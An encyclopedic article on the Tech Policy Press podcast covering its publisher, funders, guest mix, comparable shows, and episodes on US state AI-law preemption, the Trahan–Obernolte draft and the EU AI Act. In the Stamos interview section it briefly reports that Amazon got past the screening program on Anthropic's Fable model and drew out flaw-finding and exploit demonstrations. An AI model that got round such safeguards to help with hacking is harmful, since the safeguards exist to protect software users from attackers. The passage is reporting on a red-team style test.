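# The Sunday Show: Tech Policy Press's podcast on technology, democracy and AI governance

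## Who makes the podcast, who appears on it and how it compares with similar shows

The Tech Policy Press Podcast, formerly The Sunday Show, is the interview podcast of Tech Policy Press, a US nonprofit publication about technology and democracy. Justin Hendrix, its co-founder, chief executive and editor, started the podcast in February 2021 and still conducts many of the interviews. Most episodes cover the power of technology companies and how governments respond to it, including social media regulation, surveillance and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. New episodes usually appear more than once a week.

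### The publisher

Tech Policy Press began as Protego Press, a Texas nonprofit. Intellispect's *Protego Press*, a digest of its tax filings, dates the organisation to 2019, while the MacArthur Foundation's *Tech Policy Press* gives 2020. According to Tech Policy Press' *Who we are*, most of the early money came from the two founders, Hendrix and Bryan Jones, with small donations from individuals as well. Jones now chairs the board.

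Hendrix came from the business side of publishing. He spent more than a decade at The Economist, including as vice president of business development and innovation, and then ran NYC Media Lab as executive director. He also teaches at New York University and Cornell Tech, according to his Just Security contributor biography, *Justin Hendrix*.

Tech Policy Press's stated aim is "to advance a pro-democracy movement in tech and tech policy", and its stated concerns include concentrated corporate power, surveillance, racism and disinformation in elections. Its podcast is therefore not a neutral forum, although these aims don't amount to a party programme or a position on any particular bill.

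The organisation hired its first staff only in 2023 and began a fellowship programme the same year (Hendrix, Lennett and colleagues, 2023, *Top 25 Most Read Pieces on Tech Policy Press in 2023*). The masthead now lists seven people, three of them contributing editors. Outside writers supply much of the site's material, and many appear on the podcast to discuss what they have written.

### Name, format and hosts

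Hendrix (2021) introduced *The Sunday Show* on 7 February 2021 with two interviews. Caitlin Elsaesser, who studies youth violence, talked about social media's role in it. Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law, talked about Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The second episode added a news round-up with Jones. An episode in May 2021 opened with clips from a Senate hearing.

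This was closer to a magazine programme than to the present format, and the publisher's own counts show the change. *Top 10 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2021* (Hendrix, 2021) reports 54 episodes and more than 200 guests, or nearly four per episode, though the total includes audio from a conference. *The Top 20 Tech Policy Press Podcasts of 2022* (Hendrix, 2022) reports almost 100 episodes and nearly 200 guests, or about two per episode. An episode now usually consists of one conversation with one guest or a small panel, and most run between 33 and 47 minutes.

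Tech Policy Press published 86 episodes in 2025, or roughly five every three weeks (Hendrix, 2025, *Top 15 Most Listened Tech Policy Press Podcasts in 2025*). New episodes were still coming out at about that pace in September 2026, when three appeared within three days. Podcast directories give widely different episode totals, and one lists the podcast's start date a year late, so the publisher's annual figures are a better source.

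The renaming is harder to date. Hendrix called it "the Tech Policy Press podcast" as early as 2021, while its title was still The Sunday Show. The title seems to have formally changed in mid-2025, since a directory listing whose newest episode is from 24 July 2025 uses the new one.

Tech Policy Press publishes lightly edited transcripts of interviews on its website, which makes the podcast much easier to check and quote than most. Some episodes are recordings of events. Hendrix spoke to three campaigners and researchers at the 2025 Mozilla Festival in Barcelona, and interviewed the law professor Olivier Sylvain in a New York bookshop in March 2026. Episodes in May 2026 came from a civil rights meeting in Washington and from CPDP, a Brussels conference on privacy and data protection.

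Hendrix is no longer the only regular host. Ramsha Jahangir, now deputy editor, has hosted much of the European coverage and an episode on disinformation during the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan. Cristiano Lima-Strong, a former editor, covered US law and Congress, including the antitrust cases against Meta and Google. Dean Jackson, a contributing editor, interviews people who work on content moderation and disinformation. Fellows also host. Through 2025, one of them, Anika Collier Navaroli, presented *Through to Thriving*, a series in which she asked guests to imagine better futures for technology and democracy instead of reacting to the week's news. Her eleven guests included Ellen Pao, co-founder of the nonprofit Project Include, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru.

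### Who pays for it

Tech Policy Press lists its main funders by year.

| Year | Grants and donations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | Omidyar Network (for research on encrypted messaging), Knight Foundation; also an Emerson Collective fellowship for Hendrix |
| 2023 | Reset.tech |
| 2024 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, DuckDuckGo |
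| 2025 | Reset.tech, MacArthur Foundation, Knight Foundation, Ford Foundation, Omidyar Network, DuckDuckGo |

The sums are small for a publisher and have grown quickly. In 2023 the organisation took in $500,345, all from contributions, and spent slightly more. For 2024, Impala's *PROTEGO PRESS*, another digest of tax filings, shows revenue of $1.4 million and expenses of $838,500. A single grant of more than $550,000 made up about two-fifths of that revenue. It was larger than both the two-year, $300,000 award that MacArthur made in 2024 and the $150,000 recorded in the Ford Foundation's *Protego Press*. MacArthur has since committed another $600,000 for general operations over three years from 2026, noting that the organisation "continues to grow its work on artificial intelligence".

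Reset.tech, the only funder present in each of the last three years, also campaigns in the disputes the podcast covers. According to a press report reproduced by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Reset.tech aims to take on the power of Silicon Valley companies, with up to $10 million a year from the philanthropic organisation Luminate and the Sandler Foundation. eBay co-founder Pierre Omidyar backs Luminate, so the Reset.tech and Omidyar Network grants come at least partly from his fortune. DuckDuckGo, the only company in the table, runs a search engine that competes with Google, whose search monopoly case the podcast has covered.

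Tech Policy Press says that it "retains full authority over its editorial content" and that a grant does not imply endorsement of the donor. It acknowledges that it occasionally publishes people whose organisations share its funders, but says it makes those editorial decisions independently. Its policy does not require it to name the shared funder beside the article or episode, so listeners have to look up whether a guest's employer and the podcast have a donor in common.

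Published criticism of the podcast is hard to find. The closest is a profile titled *Reset* on InfluenceWatch, a site run by the conservative Capital Research Center. *Reset* calls the organization a "left-of-center" grantmaker. That label describes a donor, and any evidence that the interviews are slanted would have to come from the interviews themselves.

There is little evidence about the audience either. Hendrix ranks episodes by listens each December without giving the numbers, and an old copy of the Apple listing shows 23 ratings, a very poor guide to how many people listen. Hendrix and colleagues wrote in 2023 that government documents, court papers and academic articles had cited the publication's work, and that Barack Obama had put some of it on an AI reading list. These are the publisher's own claims about the whole site, not just the podcast. Most outside notices of the podcast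 are from institutions telling their readers that one of their own people had been a guest, such as *Jonathan Stray Interviewed on The Sunday Show*, posted by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre on AI safety.

### Who appears on it

The podcast's 15 most-heard episodes of 2025 had 29 guests, a manageable sample for checking whose views reach its listeners. The table sorts the guests by their main employer at the time. It counts advocacy, research and rights organisations as civil society groups if they are neither government bodies nor companies.

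| Type of employer | Guests | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and academic institutes | 14 | Joris van Hoboken, Emily Tavoulareas, Matthew Kirschenbaum, Jathan Sadowski, Steven Livingston, Michael Miller, Kate Starbird, Josephine Lukito, Olivier Sylvain, Dan McQuillan, Emily Bender, Alondra Nelson, David Kaye, Yaël Eisenstat |
| Civil society groups | 12 | Rebecca Williams, Mallory Knodel, Burcu Kilic, Catherine Bracy, Sarah West, Maia Woluchem, Ryan Gerety, Jacob Metcalf, Tamara Kneese, Reem Suleiman, Kevin De Liban, Alex Hanna |
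| Journalism and science writing | 2 | Karen Hao, Adam Becker |
| Tech Policy Press itself | 1 | Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow |
| AI developers and trade associations | 0 | |

A few placements are debatable. Hendrix gives no employer for Bender, McQuillan, Bracy or Hanna. Bender worked at the University of Washington, McQuillan at Goldsmiths in London, Bracy at the advocacy group TechEquity and Hanna at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Eisenstat did policy work at a New York University centre and could as easily go in the second row. Suleiman, the departing US advocacy lead of the Mozilla Foundation, comes closest to industry because the nonprofit owns the company that makes the Firefox browser. The last row would be the same under any reasonable sorting. There were no serving public officials either, though Nelson had run the White House science office under President Biden.

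In July 2025 Hendrix convened a panel on the Trump administration's AI action plan, with guests from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two research groups critical of the industry, and from the Athena Coalition. Nobody on the panel was likely to defend the plan. Books featured that year included *Empire of AI*, *The AI Con* and *Resisting AI*. Someone who heard only these 15 episodes would know the case against the large AI companies well, but would hear the companies' own case mainly as their critics describe it.

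The list of favourites is a poor sample, however, because it covers only 15 of 86 episodes and reflects listeners' choices. The most-heard episode, on the European Commission's fine on X, came out only three weeks before Hendrix compiled the ranking, so a topical subject can outweigh months of availability. People from companies do appear in other episodes. A 2022 panel on the war in Ukraine, which Nate Persily of Stanford convened, included the head of security policy at Meta and Twitter's then head of site integrity. In August 2024 Hendrix interviewed Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, about its work on open source AI. Two Google employees were guests in March 2026, but because they had signed a petition against their employer's contracts with immigration agencies. The absence of AI developers and trade associations from the most-heard episodes therefore doesn't show that Hendrix keeps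 them out, and it would take a count of all 86 episodes to establish how rare they are.

Lawmakers and officials appear more often than the 2025 ranking suggests. The podcast has interviewed Representatives Lori Trahan and Zoe Lofgren, European Parliament member Brando Benifei and New Mexico attorney general Raúl Torrez. Some panels also include guests who disagree. To discuss the outlook for child online safety in 2026, Lima-Strong brought together Common Sense Media, which campaigns for new protections; a think tank that favours age verification; and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. They disagreed about whether child online safety laws violate free expression and privacy.

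Many guests return, which lets listeners follow one person's thinking over years. Karen Hao is the best example. In 2021 she discussed how the social media business model degrades public information. She later discussed Sam Altman's brief dismissal from OpenAI in 2023, then the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek, and in May 2025 her book on OpenAI. Sylvain analysed President Trump's executive order on state AI laws in December 2025 and returned three months later to discuss his book. West was on the action plan panel in July 2025 and returned that autumn for an episode on whether AI investment was a bubble. Eisenstat appeared as an interviewer in 2021 and as a guest in 2025.

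The podcast returns to the same institutions as well as the same people, which brings expertise and continuity but sacrifices some variety. Van Hoboken belongs to the DSA Observatory, an Amsterdam research project on the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on how online platforms moderate content and manage risks. Two months after his interview, Paddy Leerssen and two others from the project came on to assess how enforcement was going. Guests also come regularly from AI Now and Data & Society, and occasionally from the publisher's own board. Desmond Patton, a board member, appeared in Navaroli's series in 2025.

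### Similar shows

Several podcasts from other organisations cover much of the same ground. *Ctrl-Alt-Speech* is a weekly discussion of online speech news between Mike Masnick, the editor of the site Techdirt, and Ben Whitelaw, who writes a newsletter on content moderation. Its format differs from an interview, but the shows' circles overlap, and Masnick has been on the Tech Policy Press podcast more than once. *Scaling Laws* comes from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, and the University of Texas law school. It covers only AI law and policy, while Hendrix also covers platforms, policing, labour and war.

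*The Sunday Show* differs most in outlook from the *Tech Policy Podcast* of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally distrusts new regulation of technology and speech. Tech Policy Press and TechFreedom had almost the same income in 2024; ProPublica's *Techfreedom* lists the think tank's revenue as $1.46 million. TechFreedom also takes formal positions on what the law should be by filing briefs in court cases. Brookings, a large Washington research institution, has published the podcast *TechTank* every two weeks since August 2020, with its own scholars as moderators.

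*The AI Policy Podcast* is the closest comparison. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan Washington think tank with a strong interest in defence, publishes it. Gregory Allen, its founding host, handed over to Aalok Mehta in April 2026. CSIS describes the show as fortnightly, but a directory lists 43 episodes in 2025, half as many as Tech Policy Press released. In many episodes the host discusses the news with CSIS colleagues. Outside guests include people from industry. In one week of March 2026, Allen interviewed Owen Larter of Google DeepMind about technical standards and two Andreessen Horowitz executives about the venture capital firm's AI policy agenda.

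Both podcasts covered the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Allen discussed it with his colleague Matt Mande in February and March 2026. Hendrix interviewed Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group.

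The two shows then interviewed Katrina Manson, two weeks apart, about *Project Maven*, her history of the Defense Department programme that has applied AI to military targeting and logistics since 2017. According to the summary in CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson*, the 61-minute conversation of 26 March covered the programme's history "and the obstacles it has overcome" for about 23 minutes, its use in support of Ukraine for 16, and the war in Iran for the last 13.

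Hendrix's 47-minute interview, published on 9 April as *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), covered the same history. Manson explained how Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who drove the programme, turned to the data company Palantir after Google's employees protested and Google declined to renew its contract. She described the first trials in Somalia, where the software assessed each video frame separately. The markers flickered so much that analysts gave up on them, until an algorithm picked out a person hiding in bushes whom no human had noticed.

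Hendrix, by contrast, opened with President Trump's threat against Iranian civilians and asked whether the people who run such wars would face democratic checks. Later he asked whether humans were still making the decisions to kill. Manson answered that military leaders like to promise a human "in the loop", while policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In her reporting from 2023 and 2024, people had been involved at six points in the cycle that leads to a strike. Computers were replacing them at three, and at one the human was becoming a supervisor, but a commander still made the final decision to fire.

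Hendrix also asked about surveillance, which the CSIS summary doesn't mention, though it may have come up. Maven takes in social media posts, and he wondered whether the system might one day mark people as enemies because of the sentiment of their TikTok videos, though he didn't know if this was happening. Manson did not agree, saying that the purpose in Ukraine had been to judge whether local people were losing the will to resist Russia, so as to decide where support would do most good. She saw the danger in domestic agencies that combine data sets in similar ways. Her reporting also complicated the story of Anthropic as a company refusing military work. Anthropic had entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but the Pentagon had not selected it.

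## The dispute over who may regulate AI in the United States

Congress has never passed a comprehensive AI law, so states have written many of the binding American rules. Since May 2025 the podcast has repeatedly covered whether a federal law should override, or preempt, those state laws and what, if anything, should replace them.

The earlier argument was about how much Congress would do. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap for AI legislation, and the podcast covered the "shadow report" that civil society groups wrote in reply. In March 2025 Alondra Nelson came on the podcast to look back at the Biden years. In May 2025 the argument turned to whether states could regulate AI at all.

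### The ten-year moratorium

On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One section would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The podcast covered the proposed ban three days later in Hendrix and Lima-Strong's *Will a Moratorium on State AI Laws Advance in the US Senate?* (2025). The episode had no outside guest and used clips of politicians to present the two sides.

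Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in state legislatures and that companies might have to follow 50 different sets of rules. He didn't want AI left unregulated, but thought the Constitution gave the job to Congress alone. Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, replied that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in a year, let alone ten, and that only Trump's "big tech billionaire bros" would benefit. Obernolte overstated the constitutional point, because states may generally regulate business that crosses their borders unless Congress overrides them or their rules burden interstate commerce too heavily. That is why the moratorium's backers needed a federal law.

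When Hendrix asked how far the ban would reach, his colleague Lima-Strong called the text "both brief and sweeping". It exempted laws of general application, so a state could still prosecute a fraud that involved AI. It also exempted criminal penalties, and he pointed out that this might lead states to criminalize AI harms they would otherwise have handled with civil rules. He stressed that the moratorium set no federal standard.

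Hendrix also asked about the moratorium's chances in the Senate. Republicans had put it in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority there, but Senate rules exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget. The House had therefore attached the moratorium to money for modernising the Commerce Department's computer systems. Some Republicans disliked it anyway, including Marsha Blackburn, who wanted to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians.

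After a five-year compromise failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. Lima-Strong had predicted that the idea would return in a defence or spending bill even if it lost, and that autumn the administration tried to revive it in a defence bill.

On Lawfare's *Scaling Laws*, Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues (2025) discussed the moratorium's defeat with Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. R Street had published an explainer, *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, which gives the supporters' reasoning that one national rule would cut the cost of operating across state lines and might encourage innovation. Lawfare's listeners could hear someone from the supporters'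 side answer questions, whereas the Tech Policy Press podcast presented the same case through Obernolte's clip and the hosts' summary.

### What the states were doing

In *How US States Are Shaping AI Policy Amid Federal Debate* (2025), Lima-Strong went on to ask what states had enacted. His guests were Scott Babwah Brennen of New York University and Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

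Brennen's answer weakened the most familiar argument for the moratorium, that companies had to obey a patchwork of state laws. Legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year but had passed only a couple of dozen. Most state laws were narrow. They required labels on deceptive political advertisements, banned AI-generated sexual images of real people, or set up commissions.

He also saw the parties moving apart. Some Republicans had once supported bills against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by automated systems in matters such as hiring. In Texas, a Republican sponsor rewrote his bill under pressure from his own party and others, and the new version covered little beyond the government's use of AI. Colorado had passed a broad anti-discrimination law in 2024, but Tsukayama said other states were hesitating because that law might not survive.

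When Lima-Strong asked whether vetoes and the threat of preemption had made states scale back their efforts to regulate AI, both guests said no. In 2024, California's governor had vetoed a bill requiring safety tests of the most advanced models. New York legislators then wrote a milder bill, the RAISE Act, to avoid the main objections, and the sponsor of the California bill borrowed from it for his next one. Tsukayama thought states should work this way, with each learning from the opposition the last one faced. She also predicted that Congress would have to offer something in exchange for preemption next time, because state legislators would not accept having their laws overridden and replaced with nothing.

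### Trump's plan and his executive order

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, and Hendrix recorded *Considering Trump's AI Plan and the Future It Portends* (2025) that day with Sarah Myers West of AI Now, Maia Woluchem of Data & Society and Ryan Gerety of the Athena Coalition. Much of the conversation was about data centres. Gerety said that towns short of money were giving tax breaks to projects that might employ 20 people after construction. Woluchem described places in Pennsylvania where the alternative to a data centre was a jail.

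Hendrix suggested that the plan amounted to a "softer moratorium" on state laws, since it would steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI rules. Myers West agreed that this was a serious threat to states already facing budget cuts, and added that the plan didn't clearly limit the threat to AI funding. But the passage Hendrix quoted in his introduction refers to "AI-related federal funding" and says that Washington should not interfere with "prudent" state laws. Hendrix didn't correct Myers West or Gerety, who went further and spoke of a "bar against any state regulation", although a state could have kept its laws and risked losing the money.

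He did challenge the panel elsewhere. When Gerety described the order against "woke AI" in government as censorship, he pointed out that supporters would see it as preventing censorship, and asked Gerety to explain. He also reminded the guests that unions disagreed about AI, with the building trades keen on data centres. He and Myers West agreed that the government's closeness to technology companies was already visible under Biden, before Trump's return.

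On 11 December, Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Three days later, in *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), Hendrix spoke with the Fordham law professor Olivier Sylvain, who had just set out his objections in the article *Why Trump's AI EO Will be DOA in Court* (2025).

Sylvain argues that an executive order instructs federal officials but does not bind the public. Those officials still need authority from Congress, which has passed nothing that displaces state AI laws. His main precedent is *Gonzales v. Oregon*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to use a drug-control law to block Oregon's assisted dying law, because Congress had not clearly given the department that power.

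The order directed the Justice Department to sue states for burdening interstate commerce. Sylvain thinks this argument has some merit, and it succeeded against a New York pornography law in the 1990s, but he considers it weaker now that companies can tailor a service to each state. The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to warn states that forcing changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models would be deceptive. Sylvain considers the FTC statement the most credible part of the strategy, but still a poor fit for a law designed for scams. An AI system's output depends on choices about data and variables, so he thinks there is often no plain truth for a state to distort.

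The Oregon case is a stronger argument against the FTC than against the lawsuits. In Oregon the department claimed the power to interpret a statute, whereas in a commerce lawsuit a judge decides what the Constitution already forbids. Sylvain's answer to the lawsuits therefore depends mostly on his claim that the burden on commerce is small, which may be true of only some state laws.

The courts have not settled the matter. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* explains that the order does not itself invalidate any state law. The Justice Department set up a task force on 9 January 2026 to challenge state laws in court. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the task force first went to court by joining a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had filed against Colorado in April. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over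 ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that a new administration proposal in July still cited the disputed Colorado law, which the state had already repealed. The repeal cannot be credited simply to the order, since Tsukayama had described the law as under threat five months before Trump signed the order.

The department also backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused on 4 September to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed. That lawsuit is about free speech, so the ruling did not test Sylvain's arguments about commerce and deception.

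After six months, the order had done little to deter states from regulating AI. Levy (2026) found in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* that states were regulating more, though with narrower laws on children's use of chatbots, AI at work and the prevention of catastrophes.

### The Trahan interview

In June 2026 Obernolte tried again, this time with a Democrat, Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. Their 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, offered the federal standard that the moratorium had lacked. Hendrix invited both and spoke to Trahan for *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026).

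He raised preemption almost immediately, said many Democrats were unhappy, and asked what had won her over. "I will preempt, but only if we're setting the strongest possible federal standard," she said. She regarded preemption without such a standard as just another moratorium.

The draft would stop states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate what happens once a developer releases a model, including its use in hiring, housing, credit and healthcare. They would also keep their general laws on privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

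In return, the largest developers would take on federal duties. The draft covers companies that have trained a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Independent verification organisations would work inside these companies and audit them continuously, and states could opt in to receive the findings. Workers who reported violations would be protected from retaliation.

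Trahan said she was still considering the right threshold. Revenue is a convenient test because it spares small firms, but it measures a company's sales, not the danger of its model. The rules would not cover a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing yet to sell, a gap Hendrix didn't ask about.

Annual funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would deal with the laboratories, would rise from $15 million to $100 million. Trahan called this a tenfold increase, though it is less than sevenfold. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

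Preemption would end in December 2029 if the bill passed in 2026. Trahan wanted to avoid repeating the example of Section 230, the platform liability law, which Congress had never had to review. An expiry date would force Congress to reconsider preemption, although it could choose to renew the ban.

Hendrix then asked Trahan about a state that wants to regulate an AI companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner, because it is harming minors. He asked whether the state must take action against the company that deploys the app and leave the developer of the underlying model alone.

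"Yes. And we want it to," Trahan replied. She conceded that the line was hard to write into law, and asked critics to point out any ambiguous wording that threatened consumer protection or civil rights enforcement. But she rejected the idea that it was impossible, since other laws, including the EU AI Act, already distinguish between the two roles.

Under the draft as Trahan described it, the state could require the app to check ages or forbid it from having sexual conversations with children, because those rules concern a product in use. The state could also sue under its ordinary consumer protection law. The draft would probably preempt a state rule on how the developer must train the model before release to keep it from encouraging self-harm. The federal duties would not replace such a rule, because Trahan designed them for catastrophic risks and the near-term effects on jobs.

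The difficult cases fall between development and product design. If an app company trains another firm's model further to make it more affectionate, that looks like development technically but product design legally. Trahan included the design of AI systems after a model's release among the powers states would keep, which favours the state, but a company facing a fine would have a strong incentive to argue the opposite. Hendrix did not follow up and moved on to how Trahan would gather comments.

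Eight state attorneys general have since used general laws to challenge an AI company's conduct on safety. On 14 October 2026 they sued OpenAI, accusing it of marketing ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Safety testing happens largely before release, but the states brought their cases under laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which the June draft would have preserved.

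The main objections came from labour and consumer groups, including the union federation AFL-CIO, Public Citizen and Public Knowledge. They feared that states would lose their power to protect people because the line was uncertain. Democratic leaders of a House AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Some criticism went too far. The headline of Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes what critics feared, but the draft explicitly preserved general consumer protection law.

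Hendrix asked Trahan what she would say to the unions, and Trahan pointed to the bill's sections on work. Employers would have to disclose when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, and the Labor Department would have 90 days to set up a research hub on AI's effects. These provisions would mostly produce information. Trahan defended that by saying Congress couldn't design good help for displaced workers without better data. Hendrix also asked whether the bill could work without a federal privacy law, and Trahan agreed that the country needed one.

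Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, but other industry groups opposed it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Obernolte argued that a clear federal framework would promote innovation while protecting people from new risks, as quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). The argument for a single federal rule is strongest for training frontier models. A company trains a model once and releases it everywhere, so it can't easily follow different training rules for different states. It can adapt an app to each state much more easily, which is Sylvain's point about commerce and roughly the distinction Trahan made.

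On 23 July the same six members who had backed the draft introduced its frontier model section as a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It would preempt state requirements on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but preserve state powers over consumer protection and the protection of minors, according to BillTrack50. Those exceptions make the companion app case somewhat safer for the state. Only a new class of "very large" developers would face continuous outside assessment. The House referred the bill to two committees, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by 9 September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027.

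### Federal action against AI companies

In February 2026, while Congress debated what to require of AI developers, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company limits military use of its AI. Hendrix discussed the decision with Duffy and Toh on 28 February. In its episode notes, Tech Policy Press described a Pentagon that wants AI for war "without limits" and a company with lines it won't cross. Anthropic would have described the dispute in similar terms.

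The second clash was about the models. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary process for testing advanced models. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order explicitly authorised no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic had to switch both off for all customers.

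In *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (2026), Hendrix interviewed Stamos, who had organised an open letter against the ban. Stamos was once Facebook's chief security officer and now works for Corridor, an AI security start-up. He explained that Fable had two protections against misuse by hackers. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a simpler program screened each request before it reached the model. Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, had found ways past the screening program.

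According to Stamos, Amazon then got Fable to find individual software flaws and write short demonstrations of how to exploit them. It did not get Fable to search a huge program for hours and produce a complete working attack, which Mythos does unusually well. He argued that other companies' models would find the same flaws with no screening, so the government had punished Anthropic over a safeguard that its competitors lacked. He also said Anthropic had no written standard to meet, whereas Boeing, when one of its aircraft is grounded, knows which rule it has broken and how to get the plane back in the air.

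The complaint about the missing standard is convincing even if Fable was more dangerous than Stamos believed. His technical comparison is less well supported. He guaranteed that a Chinese model released that day could do everything the government objected to in Fable, moments after acknowledging that nobody had yet published tests of the Chinese model's security abilities.

Hendrix pressed Stamos harder than he had pressed Trahan. He asked whether leaving model testing to the intelligence agencies would keep Congress and the public from seeing the results, and Stamos agreed that it would. After Stamos warned that Trump might lose the 21st century to China, Hendrix asked whether the race was really existential. Stamos softened his position, saying "I don't think it's totally zero-sum" and predicting that both countries would end up with good enough models. Hendrix then said he wasn't convinced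 American democracy was strong enough for the United States to present itself as the true alternative to China.

The export ban covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 remained in use. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Secretary clearer power to suspend a model, but only if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

Trahan named cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI as the reasons for her bill. Hendrix does not dismiss such risks, but he spent little time on them in these two interviews, asking instead about preemption, public distrust, unions and privacy. His introduction listed consumer and labour critics of the draft but left out a safety group, quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A listener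 would have learned why some people thought the bill took too much power from the states, without hearing why others thought it required too little of the laboratories.

At the end of his interview, Stamos said he took the threat of AI-assisted hacking seriously but doubted that rules for the leading laboratories would do much while anyone could download a capable model. He said regulation should start with consumer products, where apps that create fake nudes and chatbots that encourage suicide were already hurting people.

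## The EU AI Act and the attempts to revise it

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of general AI law that the US Congress has never passed. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. It allows high-risk uses, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, but requires companies to control the risks, keep records and let humans oversee the system. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data, and developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce severe risks. Under the original timetable, the bans were to start in February 2025, the general-purpose rules in August 2025 and most high-risk duties in August 2026. Companies had until August 2027 for AI inside products that already have their own safety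 laws, such as medical devices.

The rules for general-purpose AI models were a late addition to the Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had left them out of its 2021 proposal, and ChatGPT appeared while Parliament and the national governments were still working on the text. In *A Recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council Meeting*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed the journalist Mark Scott, who had just watched American and European officials meet in Swedish Lapland. The officials had promised a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies as a stopgap, and Hendrix asked what would come of commitments that so far existed mainly in press releases. The final Act included binding rules for general-purpose models.

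Two years later, *Addressing Questions Over Europe's AI Act, Digital Sovereignty and More* (Jahangir, 2025) cited reports that the Commission was considering a delay to the Act, under pressure from industry and the US government. Work on the technical standards was running late. The Act states its duties broadly, and the standards specify which tests or records would satisfy them. Without the standards, a company could spend heavily and still not know whether it had complied.

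### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several digital laws. Its main change to the AI Act would postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems until the standards were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest (August 2028 for AI inside regulated products). The package would also amend the GDPR, the EU's main privacy law.

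*What Is Europe Trying to Achieve With Its Omnibus and Sovereignty Push?* (Jahangir, 2025) followed four days later, with Leevi Saari of the AI Now Institute and Julia Smakman of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and data. The introduction included both the Commission's argument that the laws needed the update to work in practice and the view of civil society groups, who called the update the "biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". Tech Policy Press's episode notes leaned towards the critics, describing an omnibus that appeared "to weaken protections and tilt power toward large tech firms".

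"Rollback" overstates the delay to the AI Act, because the high-risk duties survive. But the delay still harms people, since someone whom hiring software unfairly rejects in early 2027 won't have the protection the Act would have given them under the old timetable.

Parliament and the national governments agreed on the AI part of the omnibus in May 2026, and it has since become law. They replaced the Commission's flexible deadline with fixed dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. They also banned apps that create fake nude images of real people. The dates for the rules on general-purpose AI did not change, and the Commission has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026.

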